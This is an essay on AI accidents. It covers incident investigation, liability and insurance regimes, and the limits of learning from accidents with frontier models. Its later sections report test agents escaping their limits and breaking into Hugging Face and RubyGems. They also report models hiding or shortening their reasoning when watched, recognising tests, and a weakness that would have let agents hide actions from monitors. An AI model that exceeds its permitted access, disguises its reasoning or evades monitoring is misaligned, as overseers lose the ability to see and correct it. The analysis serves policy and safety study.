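Within those limits METR did valuable work, and OpenAI showed some interest in openness by letting it in. But METR could not compel the on-call staff or their managers to explain why they let the tests continue, which is the first thing an air crash investigator would ask. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's review of its own response.

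Members of Congress have had less success than METR. On August 10, Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for the logs of several incidents. OpenAI replied on August 31 without the logs. Casar (2026) called the response "insufficient", although he thought it revealed significant security errors, including poorly isolated tests. Blumenthal wrote a week later that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures. Both letters come from critics, and Blumenthal's relies on reports by others. Neither man could compel an answer by letter, because that power belongs to congressional committees.

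OpenAI has a fair reason not to publish raw logs, which may contain stolen credentials and working attack methods. That is a reason to let an investigator read them in private, but it does not justify letting the company under investigation choose the investigator or decide what she may read.

A public investigator would also need money. Gailmard and colleagues put the 2024 budget of the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at $10 million. METR's computing credits alone were worth about $400,000, so 25 such investigations would use up the institute's whole budget and leave nothing for salaries.

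### "Some degree of accidents"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the aviation model at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference on September 15, 2026. "I do think that some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology," he said, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026), and he named the FAA and the NTSB as examples to follow. Financial Express' *‘Trust us’: Billionaire Sam Altman hits back at AI debate ‘framing’* reports that he later clarified that he was not equating the attack on Hugging Face with a plane crash, which he called much worse. He meant that the industry might never have large accidents if it learned quickly from small ones.

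This is close to the argument for near-miss reporting, and Altman deserves credit for making it about his own company's failure. But the bodies he named are part of the government, and an airline cannot decline an investigation. Zhao Ying, reporting on the speech for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, writes that Altman credited federal oversight with part of aviation's safety but maintained that AI companies could make their models safer without being forced to. They may be able to, but the Dulles crash suggests that good intentions are not enough to get a warning from one competitor to another. United had every reason to want TWA's passengers to be safe, yet its warning did not reach TWA.

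Critics of OpenAI's Sam Altman think talk of unavoidable accidents can serve as an excuse. He told a Politico podcast that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) presents the remark as a reply to Anthropic's call for slower development. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois objected that Altman should not decide which bad things humanity has to accept, according to Cybernews' *Sam Altman’s AI harms remark draws fierce backlash*. Cybernews itself complained that companies would escape responsibility while their systems did harm.

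Altman's claim is reasonable about technology in general. People accept deaths on the road because cars are useful, and nobody expects AI to be the first important technology without accidents. Pritzker's objection is about who decides and who bears the harm, and Perrow would have agreed with him, given the weight Perrow put on bystanders. The idea that some accidents are unavoidable becomes an excuse when someone uses it to conclude that a particular accident was. An independent investigation is the best protection against this, because it establishes whether anyone had a warning and could have acted on it. A company that welcomes such an investigation is more justified in talking about unavoidable accidents than one that prefers to report on itself.

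### Four obstacles

**Vague definitions.** The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists inconsistent and unclear definitions of "AI incident" as its first finding. The July attack, for example, could count as one incident, as 700 (one for each agent), or as a series that began in May. A company that reports once in July has complied under the first reading but is two months late under the last. Defining incidents by listing concrete events helps more than using general terms such as "serious".

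**Self-incrimination.** A frank report can become evidence against the company that files it. Gailmard and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, which would spare developers from punishment if they report promptly and have not been wilfully negligent. This could be too generous to a company that ignored two months of warnings, since a court might find it negligent but not wilfully so. A narrower rule would stop regulators and courts from using the report itself as evidence, but still let them use existing logs, emails and witnesses.

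Details of an incident can reveal trade secrets about how a model works, as Maas warned. Aviation and medicine deal with this by removing names and publishing summaries. That works when there are thousands of pilots, but there are perhaps half a dozen leading AI developers, so a summary that mentions the model's size and the type of test may identify the company to its rivals. An AI reporting body would have to keep more of its material confidential than NASA does, which would make it harder for the public to judge how well it works.

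A full account of how agents escaped a test also serves as instructions for repeating the escape. Computer security has an established practice for handling such details, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and nobody publishes it until the maker has fixed it. OpenAI followed the first part of this practice when it told the package server's vendor about the weaknesses its agents had used. The practice is less suited to flaws in the models themselves, because a developer may be unable to fix a model's tendency to look for ways around its limits, and waiting for a fix could then mean never publishing.

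### What emergency response teams needed

The Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) that grew out of the Morris worm shows how long this can take. Officials and researchers met five days after the worm spread. They had contained it largely because a few of them happened to have each other's phone numbers, and they agreed that someone should be in charge. The Defense Department's research agency funded the team at Carnegie Mellon.

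Silicon Prairies found that CERT was officially announced five weeks after the worm, although later testimony claimed that it existed within 72 hours. It also found that the first team was four part-time workers, some with no security background. Georgia Killcrece, who took calls about incidents, had joined as an administrative assistant and later became one of the field's important trainers.

Rebecca Slayton and Brian Clarke, who studied incident response from 1989 to 2005, concluded that the main difficulty was trust. A company that reports a break-in reveals its weaknesses to strangers. In 1988 most of the people involved belonged to a small circle of academics and administrators, but that circle could not grow as fast as the commercial internet. Building a replacement took about 15 years. Engineers wrote a standard for how a response team should describe its services, so that others would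 know what to expect, and experienced teams published a handbook for new ones. When the Melissa virus spread in 1999, much of the world still had no team to call. Teams in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region later set up their own accreditation schemes and drills, which relied heavily on personal ties, some formed over dinner at technical meetings.

CERT had little power to compel anyone, so it is a better model for sharing warnings than for investigating disasters. It became useful because people learned that it would keep a flaw secret until there was a fix. Gailmard and colleagues credit it with coordinating the response to thousands of vulnerabilities, and they think AI policy could copy its combination of government money and academic expertise. Companies would probably report less often to an advisory team that also fined them, which is a reason to keep the team separate from the regulator,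 as aviation does with NASA and the FAA.

AI developers have some advantages over the administrators of 1988. They are few, many of their safety researchers know one another, and they can use the existing network of response teams. But they also compete fiercely, and agents are improving much faster than the internet's institutions did. If an AI version of CERT also needed 15 years, it would mature in the early 2040s. A government that wants one sooner could begin as Carnegie Mellon did, with a telephone number and a handful of staff, and ask developers to report the next message board they see.

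## Who should pay for AI accidents if they are inevitable?

Under negligence law, the usual basis for a claim, an injurer pays only if it took too little care. If some accidents happen however careful everyone is, their victims get nothing, even if they had no say in the use of the technology. Strict liability would compensate them by making the injurer pay however careful it was. But no company can pay out more than it owns, so strict liability alone works poorly for catastrophes. Much of the debate about AI liability is over what to add to it.

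### The Learned Hand test

American courts often judge reasonable care by a formula named after Judge Learned Hand. Under this formula, an injurer is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the formula to AI.

Suppose an AI agent has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 million of harm, and a $10 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million, which is less than the cost of the precaution, so a developer that omits the precaution is not negligent. If the accident happens, the victims bear the whole $500 million. If the precaution cost $4 million, omitting it would be negligent.

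The formula is a sensible way to decide whether to take the precaution, since spending $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $5 million is wasteful. But it doesn't justify leaving the loss with the victims.

Negligence law can require a cheap precaution even when most of an industry doesn't take it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. OpenAI's position after the attack on Hugging Face is similar, because it could have halted its tests and accepted some delay. A negligence claim might therefore succeed in the best-known AI accident so far. Strict liability matters more for accidents that no affordable precaution would have stopped.

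It is often hard to identify a precaution against an AI failure, let alone estimate its cost. Htin gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to find tumours doctors cannot see, which means a doctor cannot check the result. When nobody can explain a failure, a court may also infer from the accident itself that somebody was careless.

### A price on the decision to deploy

Under strict liability, the developer in the example would still not buy the $10 million precaution, because paying for accidents is cheaper on average. But it would bear the $5 million of expected harm itself, so it would have reason to drop an agent that earns less than that. Under negligence law, it could profitably release an agent that earns $2 million and imposes $5 million of expected harm on other people.

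In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Weil argues that courts applying negligence law overlook the decision to undertake a risky activity at all. When a driver hits someone, the court asks whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether an AI developer had run the standard tests, not whether it should have released the model. Weil proposes that courts treat frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which the law already imposes strict liability.

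Strict liability suits Perrow's theory well because it gives a company a financial reason to consider whether to run an AI system at all. But Perrow wanted society to decide which technologies to keep, and strict liability leaves that decision to a company that can afford the damages.

The rule for dangerous activities covers only foreseeable harm, but courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable and do not require anyone to have predicted the exact sequence of events. A developer who argues that the rule excludes system accidents because they are unforeseeable by definition should therefore usually lose. For example, a developer could foresee that agents practising break-ins might break into the wrong computer without imagining a message board on a package server.

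Strict liability also gives developers a better reason to invent precautions. Suppose research could find a way to remove the $5 million risk for $4 million. The discovery would save the developer $1 million under strict liability but cost it $4 million under negligence law, because omitting the new precaution would now be negligent. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, considers this incentive especially important because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe.

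Htin prefers a stricter form of negligence. If an AI system did harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume its developer negligent unless the developer had followed a recognised process for managing risk. Texas already protects developers who follow such a process. Htin worries that strict liability for unforeseeable harm would burden innovation, and observes that the law has often begun with strict liability for a new technology and moved to negligence as people came to understand the risks. That history seems to favour strict liability for now, since people do not yet understand frontier AI's risks well. Developers could also avoid Htin's presumption through paperwork alone if courts did not examine its quality. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima, where serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance.

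The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld (2026) raises a different objection in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*. Many victims already have health or other insurance, so if a developer must also insure against their injuries, customers pay for the same protection twice, once in their own premiums and again in the price of the product. Strict liability could therefore leave people worse off unless it reduced accidents enough to justify the extra cost. This is a serious argument about everyday injuries to insured people, but it has less force for a disaster whose losses exceed what their policies cover.

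### Harm that no company can pay for

Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 million. But if the developer has only $50 billion in assets, that is the most it can lose, so its expected loss is $5 million. A $15 million precaution that removed the risk would be worth the cost to society but not to the company. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it cannot pay the full damages a court might order.

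Compulsory insurance would raise the amount at stake. The table assumes an insurer that knows the risk and charges exactly the expected payout.

| Arrangement | Most that victims could receive | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict liability alone** | $50 billion | $5 million |
| **Compulsory cover up to $200 billion** | $200 billion | $20 million |
| **Cover for the whole harm** | $500 billion | $50 million |

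With $200 billion of cover, the developer would buy the $15 million precaution, provided that the insurer could verify it and lower the premium.

Insurance also addresses developers' overconfidence. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should play only a supporting role in governing AI, worry that a reckless developer may ignore the threat of a lawsuit. Weil's answer is to require insurance coverage that increases with a model's dangerous abilities. A developer that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy the model. This requirement would also partly answer the complaint that liability acts only after harm, because the developer would have to pay the premium beforehand.

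### The nuclear precedent

The United States has required insurance for a dangerous technology, nuclear power, since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of compensation for people harmed by a reactor accident. The plant's owner must buy $500 million of private insurance for the site. If damages exceed that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. The two layers total about $15.5 billion, which a surcharge can raise to $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

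In return for the cap, owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. The arrangement worked well at Three Mile Island. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, cover was available by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, and insurers advanced them money for living expenses. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

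No American accident has exhausted the first layer, so nobody knows how the arrangement would cope with a catastrophe. The Congressional Research Service notes that damage to the public from Fukushima has exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports, while liability for a similar three-reactor accident in America would be capped at $47.8 billion. Critics therefore call the cap a subsidy. The Paris Convention, an international agreement on nuclear liability, also combines private and public money. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), it requires at least €700 million of private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together.

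In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes adapting the American model to AI. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Nobody else would be liable for those events, and developers would have to carry insurance. Trout defends the cap by arguing that courts cannot collect more than a company has, so victims gain from a cap well above the company's assets if insurance backs it. He doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly reduce their activity. But reducing an activity that does more harm than good is one of the main purposes of strict liability.

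Trout also expects insurers to act partly as regulators. With too few past disasters to calculate premiums from, they would need to inspect developers and study how failures happen. Since no single insurer could cover the risk, they would have to pool their money, which would give them a common interest in safety research. Nuclear power offers some support for this, because the industry set up its own inspection body after Three Mile Island. That body once helped force out a utility's chief executive by taking warnings that had gone unheeded to the company's board and the regulator.

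The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on the size of the pool. To match the $15 billion that 95 reactors provide, six AI developers would each have to promise $2.5 billion, and the total would cover 3 percent of a $500 billion disaster. A flaw shared by several models could also lead to claims against several members at once. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* adds that insurers and developers may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident", a problem that reporting laws share.

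Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because the public bears any damage above the liability cap. He thinks this may be tolerable for reactors, since regulators know how to make them safe, but not for AI, since no regulator could write rules that would make it safe. Perrow would have disputed the claim about reactors. Weil is still right that capped liability is better at compensating victims than at deterring accidents, because a company gains nothing by reducing expected damage if it would still exceed the cap.

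### Charging for near misses

Weil claims in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which nobody could pay compensation. He therefore proposes to collect the money earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. If an AI system did modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would charge the company for the risk as well as the harm.

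His example is an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives people into taking part. The drug injures 100 of them, at a cost of $100,000 each, so ordinary damages are $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million.

With these figures, the company bears the full risk only if every such deployment leads to a successful lawsuit. If one in ten did, each award would have to be ten times as large. Weil accepts that his scheme depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could charge for harms 1,000 times larger than the amount a company and its insurers can pay in one case. If there were only ten, each award would have to cover $100 billion of a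 $1 trillion catastrophe, which is more than most companies could pay.

The proposal also faces legal barriers. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to let these greatly exceed ordinary damages. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the ordinary damages. He believes state courts or legislatures could change the malice or recklessness requirement, and notes that some precedents support large multiples.

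Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues against Weil that the awards may violate the constitutional right to due process, and that harms which reliably indicate a larger danger may be hard to find. He also expects courts' estimates of the danger to vary widely, so companies might gain more from spending on lawyers than on safety. For example, if one expert put the July attack's chance of becoming a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, and another put it at 1 in 10 million, the punitive damages would be $100 million under the first estimate and $100,000 under the second.

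Weil answers this kind of objection by arguing that every policy on catastrophic risk requires such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. Both points are true, but a regulator can apply one estimate to every developer and revise it, while separate juries may reach very different estimates for similar failures.

Trout would instead have the government insure developers against the largest risks and charge them a fee for each training run. In the nuclear scheme, the government's fees depended on a plant's power output, so owners could not lower them by operating more carefully. Trout would base the fees on a survey of experts, using a scoring method that pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. Under certain conditions, this makes answering honestly the experts' best strategy, though he concedes that the method needs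 more testing. No government could compensate anyone for human extinction either, but a fee could still discourage developers from risking it.

### The person nearest the machine

When an automated system fails, blame often falls on the person who was supposed to supervise it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, and the supervisor protects the company and its technology by absorbing the blame.

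In the 2018 Uber crash, for example, the safety driver was streaming a television show when the car hit a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. The driver's inattention was a failing, but people lose concentration when they watch a machine that nearly always works, and Uber had made her attention more important by turning off the car's automatic emergency braking.

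Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Everyone followed it toward a blocked exit, even though it had malfunctioned earlier and a safe route was clearly marked. A law that requires human supervision may therefore provide someone to blame without protecting people much. Similarly, when social workers use predictive software, people blame them for ignoring the data if they override it and a child comes to harm, but also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates.

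The housing office whose agents paid hundreds of bills twice shows the choices. Suppose that a clerk had approved the payments.

| Who might pay | What they control | Why they may be the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer of the model** | Training, testing and built-in safeguards | It may not know what the office let the agents do |
| **The office, as deployer** | Access to the bank, limits and working conditions | It cannot inspect or retrain the model |
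| **The clerk, as user** | Individual approvals | She has 18 seconds for each payment and could not repay the money |

The office seems the best choice to pay here, because it connected the agents to the bank and gave the clerk too little time. The developer would be the better choice if the agents had ignored a clear limit on their access. Trout favours making developers pay for the most serious accidents because they know the most about their models and can best reduce the risk, especially as models become more autonomous. American nuclear law, by contrast, places liability on the plant's owner, who is more like the deployer. The choice between developer and deployer matters little when one company both develops and runs the agents, as OpenAI did in July.

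In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this clear. Read literally, this goes beyond negligence and resembles the rule that an employer is liable for wrongs its staff commit at work, however well it supervised them. It would also make it harder for a company to blame the employee closest to the accident.

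Contracts can move the cost again. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), one large AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term may be fair between two large companies that negotiated it, but a housing office has little power to refuse it. The term also cannot bind an outsider whose computer the agent damages.

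### What European law covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. It counts software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

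The directive makes it easier for people harmed by complex technology to prove their case. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company may try to rebut the presumption.

The most important provision for normal accidents is a defence that frees a company from liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This could leave victims to bear the cost of unforeseeable accidents. Knowledge gained while the product remains under the manufacturer's control also counts, so a developer that continues to update a model may lose the defence once similar failures become known.

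The directive compensates only individuals, so it would not have helped Hugging Face or the housing office. It covers only death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work at all. It also bars contracts and national laws from limiting a company's liability to an injured person, which rules out a Price-Anderson cap on these claims.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring claims based on fault by letting courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions. The European Commission withdrew it on October 6, 2025, because it thought governments were unlikely to agree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Businesses harmed by AI agents therefore depend mainly on contracts and each country's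 law.

### Bills and cases in the United States

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. It was still only a proposal when Dickinson Wright discussed it on November 9. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would extend the main federal law against hacking to two groups:

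- Operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
- Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not install reasonable safeguards.

Developers could face both civil and criminal liability, and federal and state attorneys general could ask courts to stop an operator or developer.

MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley summarised his approach as "if you break it, you pay for it". The bill's tests are recklessness and reasonable safeguards, not the strict liability that his summary suggests. The bill might well apply to conduct like OpenAI's in July, since the company was measuring its agents' ability to hack, but it would not compensate the victims of an accident that happened despite reasonable safeguards. Requiring fault makes more sense for the criminal penalties, because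 a prison sentence for an unavoidable accident would be unjust.

Other proposals go further or cover different harms. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025, which would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care. A discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would allow both negligence and strict liability claims against developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Under the draft, deployers who substantially modified a system would count as developers, and if two companies both contributed to the harm, a victim could recover the full amount from either.

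The best-known lawsuits over harm by AI concern chatbots rather than agents that take actions. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, families sued after teenagers who had become attached to chatbots took their own lives. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) expected the cases to help clarify whether AI companies owe their users a duty of care. The cases would settle less about what the companies owe third parties, such as Hugging Face, that never used the product.

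The former Federal Trade Commission official Aaron Rieke said at a panel in Washington in October 2026 that existing law on negligence, product liability and unfair business practices could all apply to AI agents (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). The claims would be against the company, since a model has no money and cannot be a defendant.

### Secrecy, proof and small developers

Liability can discourage companies from disclosing incidents, as the debate over protecting incident reports shows. This effect is probably strongest under negligence law, where an engineer's written warning is evidence that her employer knew of a risk. Under strict liability, the employer has to pay with or without the warning, so it has less reason to discourage her from writing it. The punitive damages Weil proposes would strengthen that reason again, because evidence that an accident could have been much worse would raise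 the award.

Kierans and colleagues argue that good records can also protect a careful developer. They cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers which found that thorough records of how a nuclear operator manages risk can reduce its liability. The prospect of lower liability gives careful companies a reason to document their work, but it does little to make careless companies disclose how they work.

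In discussing *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that companies might learn to eliminate the small accidents that lead to punitive damages without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore give the most weight to small harms whose prevention also reduces the risk of catastrophe.

Proof is another obstacle, because a victim has to know whom to sue. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a public software registry, to suspend new registrations. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained the letters "oai". OpenAI said it was investigating. Europe's presumptions would not solve this problem, because they help only after a claimant has found a defendant. A developer's logs might solve it, which is a reason to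 require developers to keep them.

Liability can make each company pay for its own accidents without removing all the competitive pressure that contributes to them, because some causes are too indirect to sue over. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, rivals learn from it, and OpenAI rushes to stay ahead and releases something dangerous. Victims could sue OpenAI but not Meta.

Lawsuits are also slow. Litigation over Three Mile Island ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. Weil proposes that legislators set the rules in advance, since companies respond to the damages they expect to pay. But companies can clearly predict those damages only if the rules are precise, and courts may take years to define "reasonable safeguards" for AI agents.

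Small and open developers present the hardest choice. The European directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Htin fears that strict liability for every later misuse could stifle open-source development. Insurance requirements based on a model's abilities would exempt most small developers, whose models can do little harm, but not a small group that published a very capable model. There is a good reason to cover such a group, since victims are least likely to recover anything from a developer with few assets. But a group that gives its model away has no sales revenue to pay the premium. Compulsory insurance could therefore amount to a ban on the most capable open models, and legislators who adopt it should decide whether they want that ban.

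## Do these prescriptions fit frontier models, or do they argue for a halt?

Investigators, insurers and emergency services do much of their work after something has gone wrong. A policy of living with accidents therefore works only if the harm is limited enough that people can recover from the worst accident, someone can see the failure, and people have time to apply the lesson before a worse failure comes. Aviation meets all three conditions, because a crash rarely kills more than a few hundred people, flight recorders survive it, and airlines fly the same model of aircraft for decades. Frontier models only partly meet each condition.

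### How much harm could one accident do?

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) offers a scale for cases in which people lose control of an AI system. Its researchers reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 scenarios, and compared them by how much harm they did and how hard they would be to stop. They arrived at three degrees:

- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, below the level that the US government treats as a national event.
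- Bounded loss of control: great damage that is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but possible.
- Strict loss of control: human extinction.

The attack on Hugging Face was a deviation. People can learn from deviations with little harm and from bounded losses of control only after terrible harm, but nobody would be left to learn from a strict loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a narrower definition, taken from Bengio and colleagues, in which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". By that definition, the July attack was not a loss of control, since Hugging Face shut the agents out within days.

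The harm the next accident could do depends partly on the model's abilities. OpenAI grades these under its Preparedness Framework, in which Critical is a higher threshold than High. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI graded GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and High for AI self-improvement, which no earlier OpenAI release had reached. He doubts that the model deserves a Critical grade in biology, but he is not confident of this.

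A grade measures a model's ability, and OpenAI adds safeguards before it releases the model. But a Critical grade means that we can no longer count on the model's weakness to limit the harm, so the limit has to come from the safeguards and from what the model can reach. Booth (2026) observes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the same behaviour could have been much worse inside a hospital or a power grid than it was at Hugging Face.

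In the autumn, while OpenAI was testing its defences, its agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by several popular web programs. An attacker could have used the flaw to run commands on the affected systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI reported the flaw, and Brotli's developers released a corrected version. An agent already outside its limits that found such a flaw in a widely shared component could do far more damage than the agents did in July.

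Developers can withdraw a model that runs on their own computers, but not one whose weights people have downloaded. The worst accident with an open-weight model therefore includes whatever its users do with it for years after its release, with or without the original safeguards. Open models have trailed closed ones by months, so limits on access can delay this risk but probably not prevent it.

### Can anyone see the failure?

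Investigators could reconstruct the July attack largely because the agents had written out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led the inquiry with METR, said the reconstruction would have been much harder without those records. Days after the inquiry's report came out, OpenAI disclosed that the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models. In one test, the model wrote less reasoning because researchers had told it that someone was watching.

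Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that Astra was also more likely to disguise its reasoning, though it could not yet do so consistently on harder problems. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra went further, evading this kind of monitoring better in some tests and showing more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model can tell a test from ordinary use, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

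Developers have other ways to monitor a model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI now runs classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine what the agent did as well as what it wrote. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

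An agent's actions leave traces even when there is no readable record of its reasoning. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion without seeing any of the agents' reasoning. Losing readable reasoning may therefore hurt investigators' ability to explain an incident more than their ability to detect it. An investigator would still know that an agent had broken in, but she would find it harder to tell whether it had misunderstood its task, copied other agents or deliberately ignored a limit, and each of these calls for a different remedy.

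Action monitoring has gaps too. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that they had not verified this. OpenAI's own tests found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. This is more reassuring about careless agents than about capable ones, which might be able to exploit a more difficult route.

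Outsiders often have only the developer's account. Google DeepMind concluded that its Gemini 4 models were "highly unlikely" to cause severe harm. In November, Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research replied that the company's safety reports do not show that the risk of losing control is low.

### Is there time to learn?

The nuclear industry had eighteen months before Three Mile Island to pass on the warning from Davis-Besse, and its reactors stayed the same during that time. By contrast, the lead in frontier AI capability has changed hands about every seven weeks by Epoch AI's count, which works out to about eleven times in eighteen months.

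The investigation of the July attack was quick by the standards of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI and METR published their findings on August 26, 46 days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. But the public had only eight days to absorb what had gone wrong before OpenAI launched its next generation of models, GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning was harder to monitor.

The short interval between models matters more for some lessons than for others. Rules that test machines must not share credentials and that staff must stop a test when they can't explain an alarm are as useful for the next model as for the last one. Findings about why a particular model ignored its limits may not apply to the next one, which has had different training. The short interval is therefore a bigger problem for alignment than for control, which gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's preference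 for spending on control.

Even simple lessons can spread slowly. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause of the flaw in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. They did not release a new version at the time, so users did not get the correction. OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' past activity in October, three months after the attack. By then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity.

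The interval between models is a human choice, unlike the physics of a reactor. If the problem is that investigations take longer than product cycles, a developer could delay its next model until the investigation is finished. This is a good argument for slowing down, but on its own it does not justify stopping permanently.

### Will there be warning shots?

OpenAI itself described the attack on Hugging Face as a "warning shot". One of the main disputes about how much caution is needed is whether more warning shots would come before a serious AI accident.

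Maas, who doubted that people would recognise a near miss with an opaque system, wrote in 2018 that "we may not get many warning shots". He added that a system's past performance might not prepare people for the scale of its eventual failure. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor instead take the incidents of 2026 as support for their "continuity hypothesis", the view that AI's dangers become visible while they are still small. They also point out that the public reacted fiercely to fairly small harms, and they credit the AI safety community with keeping up the pressure. They say that whether companies change their behaviour as a result is still an open question and a test of their framework.

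Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, also expect control to slip gradually rather than all at once. But a gradual loss may go unnoticed, as *are we existentially threatened by the type of ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains. The post describes the July agents as "score-seeking", meaning that they pursued a high score by whatever means and gave little weight to being caught later. Such models will probably cause more and worse incidents, which may alert people to the risk. But if developers respond in the obvious way, by training away every kind of misbehaviour they notice, the kinds they don't notice may remain.

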